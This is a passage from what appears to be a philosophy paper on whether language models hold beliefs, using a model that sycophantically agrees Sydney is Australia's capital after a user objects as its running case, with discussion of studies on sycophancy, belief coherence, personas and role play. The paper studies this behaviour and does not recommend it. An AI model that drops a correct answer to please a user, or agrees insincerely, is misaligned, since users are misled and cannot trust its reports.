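These changes are much smaller than the flip from 0.95 to 0.20, which requires a factor of 76 in the odds. On the same two-way reasoning, a factor of 3.2 corresponds to treating the user as about 76% reliable and a factor of 1.2 to about 54%. The questions were also uncertain, so another person's opinion ought to count for more than it does on the capital of Australia. When these models state probabilities, they show far less trust in the user than the testimony interpretation needs. The comparison is indirect, because the models hadn't given an earlier answer and nobody contradicted them.

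In all six models, the user's opinion moved the stated probability significantly further than the third party's did. Atwell and colleagues treat the extra movement as sycophancy. That interpretation is convincing for Llama 3.2 1B, which the third party's opinion barely affected, but less convincing for GPT-4o mini, where the third party's opinion accounted for most of the change. It may be reasonable to give slightly less weight to a report of what somebody else thinks, which is hearsay, than to a user's own "I think so".

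*BASIL* also compares the models with Bayes' rule. For each outcome *X* and piece of evidence *E*, Atwell and colleagues asked a model how likely *X* was, how likely *E* would be if *X* were true, and how likely *E* would be if it were false. These answers imply a probability for *X* given *E*:

P(*X* given *E*) = P(*E* given *X*)P(*X*) ÷ [P(*E* given *X*)P(*X*) + P(*E* given not-*X*)(1 − P(*X*))].

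If a model puts the probability of *X* at 0.4, of *E* given *X* at 0.6, and of *E* given not-*X* at 0.2, it should put the probability of *X* given *E* at 0.24 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.67. If it gave 0.9 instead, it would have over-updated. Even without anyone's opinion in the prompt, the typical error (a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large errors) ranged from about 20 percentage points in GPT-4o mini to 45 in Mistral 7B.

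Atwell and colleagues report that, where a model had already over-updated, a sycophantic shift increased its error. This had to happen because they selected cases in which the stated probability was already too high and the user's opinion pushed it higher. Their Bayesian standard also doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a model that gave a well-informed user exactly the right weight would still appear to make an error. The comparison between the user and the third party is therefore the better test of whether a model is responding to testimony.

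### Predicting many decisions from one belief

The testimony interpretation assumes that the model's answers depend on a credence that the user's word can change. Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test a version of this assumption in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask whether one hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, can predict many different behaviours.

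The experiment had three tasks. In the first, the model decided whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly the werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two experimental conditions would produce a higher result in a social science study. Each task had 500 cases, and for each case the model gave 16 separate outputs: a numerical probability, two ratings on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions.

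Most of the decisions came in matched versions. Suppose the model assigns a 12% probability to a patient having kidney disease. If missing a case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary test, the threshold for testing is 10%, so the model should recommend the test. If missing a case is only four times as bad, the threshold is 20% and it should not. It should accept a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, because the threshold is again 10%.

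Smolin and Wilder wrote *z* for the hidden degree of belief and assumed that the chance of a "yes" depends on it as follows:

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × (log-odds of *z*), with β greater than 0.

The numbers α and β can differ between kinds of decision, but β must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without a restriction like this, the exercise would prove nothing, because a single number can encode any behaviour if the decoding rule is complicated enough. The formula was fitted on some cases. For new cases, *z* was inferred from one group of outputs and used to predict the others.

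For the most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons (guessing would give 50%) and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation. They remained accurate for a kind of decision, or a whole subject, that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive success of all the other outputs combined.

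This is good evidence that a capable model can have something that plays the role of a credence, at least as interpretationists understand it. But it doesn't show what the model believes after a flip, because all the decisions were single replies to a prompt, with no user disagreeing and no earlier answer to defend. Smolin and Wilder suggest other kinds of task for future work.

In a further test, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five different passages of reasoning about each case and were asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half the variation in a model's answers to a case depended on which passage it had written. On this measure, then, a model's degree of belief can change within a conversation because of the text so far, with no new facts about the case. That makes a real change of mind after pushback more plausible, though a user's assertion may not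 affect a model in the same way as its own reasoning.

An experimenter could extend the method to flips by asking for the 16 outputs just after a model has agreed to a false answer, then applying the formula fitted in calm conversations. If the testimony interpretation is right, a single lower value of *z* should predict the stated answer, the bets and the decisions. If the pleasing interpretation is right, the bets should fit a high value of *z* and the stated answer a low one, and adding a second number to the formula for the desire to please should improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder tried a second hidden number in their calm conversations, and it made no detectable difference.

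#### Incoherent updating and action

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report less orderly behaviour in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*. After new evidence, models' stated probabilities differed by up to 30%, on average, from the correct update of their earlier ones. On a betting market, the models often did not bet in the direction of their own beliefs. They were also moderately inconsistent in how they responded when users challenged their answers. Strong models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task had these problems too.

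Pal and colleagues' results conflict with Smolin and Wilder's partly because the two papers use different standards. Smolin and Wilder's formula lets α and β vary between kinds of decision, so a model that gives a probability of 60% but turns down a generous bet can still count as coherent if it is always that cautious about bets. Pal and colleagues count it against a model when its actions don't fit its beliefs. The tasks also differ in difficulty, since updating on a series of events is harder than making one decision about a patient.

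The results on betting weaken one test of what a model believes after it flips its answer. If a model says "Sydney" and then bets on Canberra, the bet is some evidence that it still believes the capital is Canberra. But that evidence is weak if the model often bets against its beliefs even when nobody has objected. The experimenter should first check that the model's bets match its answers in conversations without objections, at least on questions about capitals.

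### Flips as irrational changes of mind

Suppose a user says that Sydney is Australia's capital, and the model's answer, bets and bookings all switch to Sydney, whether or not the user is an expert. The interpretation that the model believed the user's testimony explains the switch, but not why the user's expertise made no difference. The interpretation that the model is trying to please the user doesn't easily explain the bets and bookings. An interpreter who insists on perfect rationality may conclude that the model has no belief about the capital.

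Davidson's "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982) offers another possibility. It describes a man who moves a branch off a path in a park so that nobody will trip over it. On his way home he worries that the branch may be dangerous in its new place, so he goes back and returns it to the path. He has a reason for going back, and doing so is irrational only if he thinks that, all things considered, his reasons for carrying on home are better.

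Davidson holds that in such cases one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. In wishful thinking, for example, wanting to be healthy may cause someone to believe that they are healthy, although the desire is no evidence that they are. To explain this, Davidson suggests that a mind can have partly separate divisions, each fairly rational in itself, and that a state in one division can affect another division as an outside force would.

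The model may likewise have come to believe that the capital is Sydney because it wanted to please the user by agreeing. Like the testimony interpretation, this one predicts that the model will name Sydney to a third party and book hotels there, but it doesn't predict more deference to experts. It also predicts fewer flips with a user who enjoys being corrected, because the model would then want to correct the user instead of agreeing.

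We can interpret a model charitably and still call its flips irrational, as long as the irrationality is local. Davidson thinks that we can identify a belief as irrational only against a background of many beliefs that make sense together. A model that flips about capitals but otherwise reasons well about Australia provides enough of that background, and Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models provide it on other subjects too. If a model's updates and actions were as disorderly everywhere as the worst that Pal and colleagues report, we would have less reason to ascribe beliefs to it at all, and so a weaker case for calling its flips irrational.

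### When two interpretations fit equally well

Even a good deal of evidence may fit more than one combination of belief and desire. A single agreement at ordinary stakes shows only that *w* is greater than (2*c* − 1)*L*. This could be true of a model with a credence of 0.95 and a strong desire to please, or of one with a credence of 0.20 and no desire to please. Varying the stakes separates these two, since only the first would return to Canberra if the stakes were high enough. But the point at which it returns doesn't fix its exact credence, because a model with a lower credence and a weaker desire to please could return at the same point. To separate those, the experimenter would also have to vary the penalty for a wrong answer separately for each city.

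If more testing would break a tie between two interpretations, the tie reflects only our ignorance. Interpretationists disagree about whether any tie could survive all possible tests. Lewis was confident that no important tie would. He said that if someone proved that the known constraints permitted two quite different interpretations of Karl, that would show we hadn't yet found all the constraints. For a model that flips its answer, he could look for a further constraint in the physical facts, which he allowed the interpreter to use from the start. Those facts would include whatever the model's activations reveal.

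Davidson expected some indeterminacy but thought it harmless. Two interpretations might use different beliefs and meanings to record the same facts, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit use different numbers to record the same temperature. The analogy fits OLMo-2's "You're right", which we can translate as agreement that the model immediately takes back or as mere politeness. But it fits the choice between Canberra and Sydney poorly if the two interpretations lead us to expect different bookings, because changing the temperature scale doesn't change what we expect to happen.

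Dennett accepts a stronger kind of indeterminacy. In "Real Patterns", two observers find different patterns in the same behaviour. Each makes mistakes in different places, but both predict well enough to make money by betting. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which observer has found the subject's real beliefs. Suppose that, after a flip, a model treats Canberra as the capital in half its bookings and Sydney as the capital in the other half, with no detectable difference between the two sets of bookings. One observer says the model believes the capital is Canberra and counts the Sydney bookings as errors, and the other does the reverse. They predict the bookings equally well, so on Dennett's view there is no fact about which city the model believes is the capital.

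Goldstein and Levinstein raise the more general possibility that language models are so unlike familiar minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts of mind apply to them. Two interpretations can fit the model's answers about Canberra equally well even if that possibility is false. Both observers may agree that the model believes that Canberra is a city in Australia and that the user said "Sydney". An interpretationist can ascribe those beliefs, because every good interpretation includes them, without ascribing a belief about which city is the capital.

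Dennett's case resembles Schwitzgebel's in-between belief, in which a subject matches part of the pattern for a single belief. But in Dennett's case, each observer ascribes a complete and definite belief, and nothing in the subject's behaviour makes one ascription better than the other.

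## Belief relative to a context, a conversation or a role

Dennett's two observers can't settle which city the model believes is the capital, because nothing distinguishes its bookings in Canberra from its bookings in Sydney. In the Canberra profile, however, the user's objection distinguishes the two answers. Perhaps the model believes each answer only relative to a situation, or perhaps the believer is smaller than the whole model, such as a single conversation or a character. It is also possible that the model isn't expressing a belief when it answers "Sydney".

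### An atlas of beliefs

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis drew on his contradictory beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway to propose that a person's beliefs come in fragments, each consistent in itself, and that different fragments guide the person at different times. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, explains the idea using Frank Ramsey's description of belief as a map by which we steer. On the fragmented view, a person has an atlas and steers by different pages in different places. In Egan's version of the story, Lewis points one way for north when walking along Nassau Street and another way when on the train.

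Egan argues against saying that Lewis had one map with a contradiction in it. Someone who steered by an impossible map all the time might choose directions at random or give up, but Lewis got about quite sensibly in each place. The model likewise gives a sensible answer in each conversation and never behaves as though Australia had an impossible geography.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, turn the atlas into an access table, which lists the situations in which a subject has to respond and the information the subject can use in each. Their character Jack can say which apartment Beatrice Ogden lives in, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, her apartment, he can't remember. An access table for the model might look like this.

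| Situation | Information available to the model |
|---|---|
| A plain question about the capital | The capital is Canberra |
| A travel plan, with no objection from the user | The capital is Canberra |
| The user has asserted that the capital is Sydney | The capital is Sydney (in 75 replies out of 100) |

The table is more informative than the statement that the model believes both answers. Another model might answer "Sydney" when asked plainly and "Canberra" to anyone who insists on Sydney. We could say that it believes both answers too, but its table would be the reverse of this one. Elga and Rayo make the same point with two witnesses to a crime. One picks bearded men out of line-ups but helps an artist sketch a beardless man, and the other does the opposite.

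An access table doesn't imply that the subject has stored anything in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison with a bookseller, whose customers may not care whether it stores a book or prints it on demand, as long as the book arrives quickly. The access-table account suits a language model, which computes every answer afresh. Dispositionalists and interpretationists can also accept this kind of fragmentation, whereas Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's version requires separate stores.

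The situations may need to include tasks as well as circumstances. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker in which a man plays expert chess but sincerely gives his friends terrible advice about their games. A model that told the user "Sydney" while booking a hotel in Canberra would resemble him, and its table would need one row for answering the user and another for booking the hotel.

Fragmentation fits some flips better than others. Philosophers devised it for people who have information and fail to use it. When a power cut turned off the television, for example, a friend of Egan's went upstairs to check email on a computer that had no power either. A model that drops "Canberra" after a bare "Are you sure?" may be making a similar mistake, because nobody has told it anything new about Australia. But a user who says "Sydney" supplies an answer, and the model might have adopted another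 city just as readily. The table then needs the general row "if the user names a city, that city is the capital". That row describes how the model takes in new information, rather than information about Australia that it has trouble reaching. We would call a person who took in information that way gullible rather than fragmented.

Egan does allow for fragments that appear one after another. We can identify them by the lack of any plausible series of updates leading from the earlier beliefs to the later ones. The fall from 98 to 25 meets this criterion, because the user's remark is far too weak as evidence to justify such a large drop. However, an irrational change of mind would also meet the criterion.

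Elga and Rayo suggest ascribing a belief to a subject when its table predicts enough of the dispositions that usually go with that belief. They reject the principle that a subject believes whatever appears somewhere in its table. By their standard, the third row does not yet show that the model believes anything about Sydney, and the model's overall state may still be in between.

### Possibilities taken seriously

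Roger Clarke's "Belief Is Credence One (in Context)" (2013) makes belief relative in a different way, and Daniel Greco has defended a similar view. On Clarke's account, to believe a claim outright is to have a credence of 1 in it, relative to the possibilities you currently take seriously. Suppose you believe that your car is where you parked it. If a neighbour mentions a series of car thefts, you start to take theft seriously, your credence drops below 1, and you no longer believe outright that the car is there, although you have learned little about your own car.

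Suppose the model's odds on Canberra are 49 to 1 whenever it considers Sydney. When a user asks the plain question, it ignores Sydney and has a credence of 1 in Canberra. The user's objection makes Sydney a serious possibility, and the credence falls to 0.98. The model has lost its outright belief, so it might hedge or offer to check.

That would explain a model that withdraws its answer without giving another, as Llama-3.2-1B did about 8% of the time, but not a model that agrees the capital is Sydney. Even if the model takes Sydney seriously, Canberra is still 49 times as likely, so the model should still prefer "Canberra" if it has to name a city. To believe outright that the capital is Sydney, it would have to stop taking Canberra seriously moments after naming it, and considering a wider range of possibilities wouldn't cause that.

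### Beliefs that should survive objections

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, which he set out in a 2014 paper and then in *The Stability of Belief* (2017), seems to count against ascribing the belief at all. On this theory, a perfectly rational person believes *X* exactly when

P(*X* given *Y*) > *r*

for every possibility *Y* that the person has not ruled out, where the threshold *r* is at least 1/2. To rule *Y* out is to believe that it is false. The graded measure of stability described earlier counts the share of claims that leave a belief standing. Leitgeb requires that they all do. The reason is practical, because people make plans on the basis of their beliefs, and a belief that collapsed at every turn would be useless for planning.

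Let *X* be the claim that Canberra is the capital, and let *Y* be the claim that a user will say "Sydney". If the model's answers reveal its probabilities, P(*X* given *Y*) is 0.25, which is below any threshold Leitgeb allows. So the model could rationally believe *X* only if it also believed that no user would ever say "Sydney". That would be a strange belief, since the mistake is common, and the model would have to give it up the first time a user said "Sydney".

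Leitgeb's theory allows a reply, because it lets the context determine which distinctions the person is drawing. If the only question is which city is the capital, the possibilities are Canberra, at 0.98, and Sydney, at 0.02. The belief is stable over these possibilities, but it stops being stable when they also include the user's reaction. This is a principled kind of context-relative belief, since the question under consideration fixes the context. But it is little help to someone who wants a model to correct a colleague's mistakes, because that task requires taking the colleague's reaction into account.

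The apparent violation also depends on treating answers as probabilities. A model that said "Sydney" while its credence in Canberra stayed at 0.98 would still satisfy Leitgeb's condition. Since the theory concerns rational belief, a model that did violate the condition might have an irrational belief rather than no belief.

### The model, the conversation and the persona

If the believer is something smaller than the model, the two Canberra conversations may involve different believers. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares several candidates for the believer.

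| Proposed believer | What it consists of | What follows about the flip |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights and architecture, in every conversation | One believer gives both answers |
| The virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | One believer changes its answer, and a new conversation has a new believer |
| The thread | The whole conversation, even if the product switches models partway | The same, even after a switch of model |
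| The instance-persona | The part of one conversation in which one character, or persona, is active | The same, unless the flip also changes the persona |
| The model-persona | The mechanisms at work whenever a given persona is active, in any conversation | If the persona is the usual assistant, one believer gives both answers |

The best-known argument for threads comes from Chalmers, who wants to identify what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. As Beckmann and Butlin summarise his criteria, it should be a single system that really processes the conversation, lasts through it, and has coherent apparent beliefs and desires, including the ones we ascribe to it. The model in the abstract fits these criteria poorly because it doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different ones. A particular piece of hardware also fits them poorly, because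 a data centre in New York may process one message and one in Texas the next, while each machine handles many other conversations at once.

Chalmers therefore chooses a series of instances, each of which inherits the conversation so far from the previous one. Congdon quotes him describing this link as roughly one of memory. The resulting entity is virtual, but Chalmers thinks it is no less real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares it to a retailer's online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world.

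Simon Goldstein reaches a similar view from interpretationism. In a comment on a post by pauldfr, he writes that each conversation is a separate agent, and that much talk of personas comes from "a misguided attempt to find a single set of beliefs and desires" for a whole model.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation. He argues that successive steps share only a transcript and a set of weights, which is too little to connect the states of a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also uses numbers it computed at every earlier position in the text. When Llama 3 70B processes the token after the first 100, it has 64,000 such links to earlier positions. These links can carry something like an intention. For example, before Claude wrote a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was already active, and the line ended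 with that word.

So when the model answers the user's objection, it can draw on the state it was in when it said "Canberra". But Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same model could reread the transcript on another server and compute almost exactly the same numbers. The links carry a lot of information, but the text and the weights together determine nearly all of it. A different model would compute different numbers from the same transcript, which is why Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads. If a chat product sent the user's objection to a second model, they would say that a new believer had disagreed with the old one, whereas on Chalmers's view one interlocutor would have changed its answer.

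#### A flip within one conversation

Making belief relative to the conversation removes the conflict between the two Canberra conversations, but the flip happens within one conversation. When the model answers "Canberra" and then agrees to "Sydney" after the user objects, it has either changed its mind or said something it doesn't believe. Those are two of the verdicts we started with, and treating each conversation as a separate believer doesn't settle which is correct.

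It also leaves open what the model as a whole believes. Goldstein would say we should stop asking. But if 98 of 100 new conversations start with the same answer, the believers in them must have inherited something in common. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* gives some evidence of this. A model's responses after one passage of reasoning helped predict its responses to the same case after a different passage, although responses after the same passage were usually better predictors. We could call what the conversations share the model's belief, or a tendency to start conversations with that belief. A developer who wants to know how the model will answer the next user can use either description.

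#### Whether a flip changes the persona

On the instance-persona view, one mind could replace another when the model flips its answer. Beckmann and Butlin define a persona as a stable profile, recognisable across occasions, that we can interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. In one experiment they discuss, Qwen 3 32B gradually stopped behaving like a helpful assistant and started to claim that it was conscious. On the instance-persona view, one mind had replaced another. If a flip were a change of that kind, the assistant would believe that Australia's capital is Canberra and its successor would believe that it is Sydney, so neither would contradict itself.

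However, the character that apologises for its mistake about Australia seems to be the same helpful assistant that made it. A new persona should also behave differently on unrelated subjects, but agreeing that the capital is Sydney needn't change what the model says about chemistry. Researchers have found directions in activation space associated with sycophancy, but Beckmann and Butlin count something as a persona only if the model tends to settle into it and is hard to move out of it. They find partial evidence for three: the assistant, an "evil" persona and one that claims to be conscious. Unless somebody finds a sycophantic persona that meets the same standard, we should treat the flip as something the assistant does.

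On the model-persona view, the assistant is a single mind that appears in many conversations. The same mind says "Canberra" in one conversation and "Sydney" in another, so the original conflict returns.

Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment that suggests a test for flips. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B was claiming to be conscious and, without changing the text, shifted the stored numbers from the model's earlier turns towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a ghost in the machine every time with the original numbers, and a language model every time with the altered ones. An experimenter could similarly alter the numbers stored while the model was agreeing to Sydney. If its next booking moved back to Canberra, the booking would depend on the model's state when it agreed, not only on the words in the transcript.

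### Saying "Sydney" without believing it

Michael Bratman's "Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context" (1992) offers a reason to reject context-relative belief. Suppose you are deciding whether you can afford a building project, and the estimates vary widely. Because running out of money would be a disaster, you plan as if the cost will be at the top of the range. If someone offered you a bet on the actual cost, you would reason from your best estimate instead. You *accept* the high figure for planning, but your belief about the cost is the same in both cases. Bratman holds that acceptance, unlike belief, can reasonably vary with context. So if the model treats Sydney as the capital only for the sake of one exchange, we should say it accepts the claim in that exchange.

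L. Jonathan Cohen, in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), adds that acceptance is voluntary. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, which one can drop at will, whereas believing it means being disposed to feel that it is true. Models may not have such feelings, but the ability to drop a premise suggests a test. After the model has agreed that Sydney is the capital, the user could say, "Drop any assumptions we made earlier for convenience, and fill in this form for a delivery to the capital." A model that had only accepted the claim should write "Canberra", while one that believed it should still write "Sydney", because it would not be treating the claim as an assumption made for convenience.

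A model might also write "Canberra" because it took the request as a hint that its last answer was wrong. An experimenter can check for this by making the same request after the model has correctly named Paris as the capital of France. If the model changes that answer too, the test is measuring how readily the model responds to such hints.

#### Role play

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) thinks it is misleading to speak of the beliefs of a bare model, which does nothing until someone builds a system around it. Talk of belief becomes more appropriate as the system does more. For conversational systems, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) suggests thinking of the model as playing a character. Shanahan also describes models as playing a distribution of characters at once.

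Role play gives a natural reading of the fourth row of the Canberra profile. After the user says "Sydney", the text so far fits both an assistant who stands firm and one who gives way, and sampling produces the second about three times as often. The second assistant may have been persuaded or may be giving way out of politeness, so identifying the character whose belief is in question doesn't settle what that character believes.

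To check whether the model itself has changed its mind, an experimenter could present the transcript as a conversation between a user and some other assistant, then ask the model to tell a third person the capital. The transcript still contains the user's testimony, so a model that had accepted it as evidence should still say "Sydney". A model that was only playing a yielding assistant should say "Canberra", and so should one that had been flattering the user, because the user is no longer its audience. To tell role play from flattery, the experimenter could cast the model as a strict geography teacher in the original conversation. If the role controls the answer, the model should keep saying "Canberra" even when the user would plainly prefer agreement.

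Beckmann and Butlin report that Sturgeon and colleagues (2026) found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of truth stayed largely intact. Training that made a model broadly malicious changed those representations more. If a model is only playing a shallow role when it agrees that the answer is Sydney, its representations of truth should also stay largely intact.

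#### Fiction

Shanahan describes the model as playing a part, whereas Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, attributes the make-believe to the people who use it. Mallory argues that a chatbot's outputs literally mean nothing, because no communicative intention lies behind them, but that users can learn from them by treating them as if they meant something, much as we learn from an instrument by reading its dial. On this view, the assistant's belief that the capital was Canberra and its later change of mind are part of the fiction, and only the user actually believed anything.

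The tests with forms and transcripts can't refute this view, because a fictionalist can include any pattern of behaviour in the story. Evidence of something like communicative intentions would count against it. The "rabbit" representation is modest evidence of that kind, though planning a rhyme is very different from intending to tell someone something. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects that a fictional character such as Frodo never responds to a reader, whereas a model responds to what the user has just said. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out fictionalism, because a thermostat also responds to its surroundings and we can still pretend that it feels cold.

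The remaining possibility, the pleasing interpretation, is that the model agrees insincerely. This is a stronger claim about the model than saying it accepts the answer, because a model can accept a claim openly and for a good reason. Suppose the system invites the model to add a note that the user will never see. A model that has changed its mind has reason to write "Sydney" there, but an insincere one doesn't. The note "Sydney accepted for this exercise" would be evidence of acceptance.

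### Cutting contexts to fit the answers

We can ascribe coherent beliefs to any inconsistent system if we are free to choose the contexts. Imagine a program that answers "Canberra" when its clock shows an even number of seconds and "Sydney" when it shows an odd number. We could say that it believes Canberra in even contexts and Sydney in odd ones. Egan recognises this danger, as do Elga and Rayo. If the contexts are narrow enough, an ascription of beliefs only lists what the system does, and no behaviour could count against it.

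In the Canberra profile, the model still answers "Canberra" in 25 of 100 conversations after a user asserts that the capital is Sydney, so a single context contains both answers. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, give each choice condition its own credence function and have the agent maximise expected value. If the model assigns 0.25 to Canberra in that condition and only correct answers have value, it should say "Sydney" every time, and the 25 "Canberra" replies are errors. We could remove the errors by dividing the context again, but if the conversations are otherwise identical, they differ only in the random draws during sampling, and a random draw is not a context in any ordinary sense. A defender of context-relative belief therefore has to tolerate some inconsistency inside a context.

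Congdon's criticism of Chalmers leads to the same problem for believers. A system can switch models from one token to the next, so Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of the single token. A believer that lasted for only one token would never contradict itself, because it might not last long enough to give even a one-word answer such as "Canberra".

To draw contexts independently, an experimenter would have to start from something other than the model's answers about the capital. They could fix three contexts in advance: nobody objects, the user objects without naming an alternative, and the user names a wrong city. They would use fifty countries to work out what the model treats as the capital in each context, then predict what it will do with fifty others. The predictions should cover bookings and distances as well as answers. If the experimenter instead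 drew separate contexts for each country, they could fit the first fifty perfectly but could not predict anything about the rest. There must also be a possible result that would lead them to withdraw the ascription, such as bookings unrelated to the answers.

Elga and Rayo reply to the triviality objection in the same spirit. They want the situations in an access table to be fine enough to account for as many of the subject's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Scientists face a similar choice when they fit a curve to data, since a curve through every point usually predicts the next one badly. Elga and Rayo don't require the rows to match parts of the subject's mind, because they want the tables to apply to creatures with very different internal structures. Egan thinks the right constraints depend on the theorist's aims.

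This reply works against the general charge of triviality. We can write a short table for the program with the clock, but only because we know its rule. Knowing whether the context is even or odd doesn't help us predict the program's bookings unless they depend on the clock too. The reply is less useful for the flip. "The user has named another city" is a broad context that we can specify in advance, so it passes the first test. If the model's bookings and distances also switched to Sydney there, we could fairly say that it believed the answer was Sydney in that context. But we could also describe the same behaviour as an ordinary change of mind.

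The two descriptions imply different behavior when the context ends. If the pressure stops and no new evidence about Australia appears, a model with a context-relative belief should go back to answering "Canberra" in the same conversation, while a model that has changed its mind should keep its new answer. Some models do go back, but we would also expect this if they had only been insincere.

Firmer boundaries between contexts could be sought inside the model, and the most developed proposal uses personas. Beckmann and Butlin describe a study by Lu and colleagues (2026), who had three open models play 275 characters and recorded their activations. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters in Gemma 2 27B, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. If models settle into a few distinct regions of such a space, those regions would mark out contexts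 independently of the models' answers about capital cities. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for the space comes from one study of relatively small models, and that the evidence for distinct regions is only partial. Even if the regions exist, a flip probably happens inside the assistant's region, so the two answers would belong to one context and still conflict.
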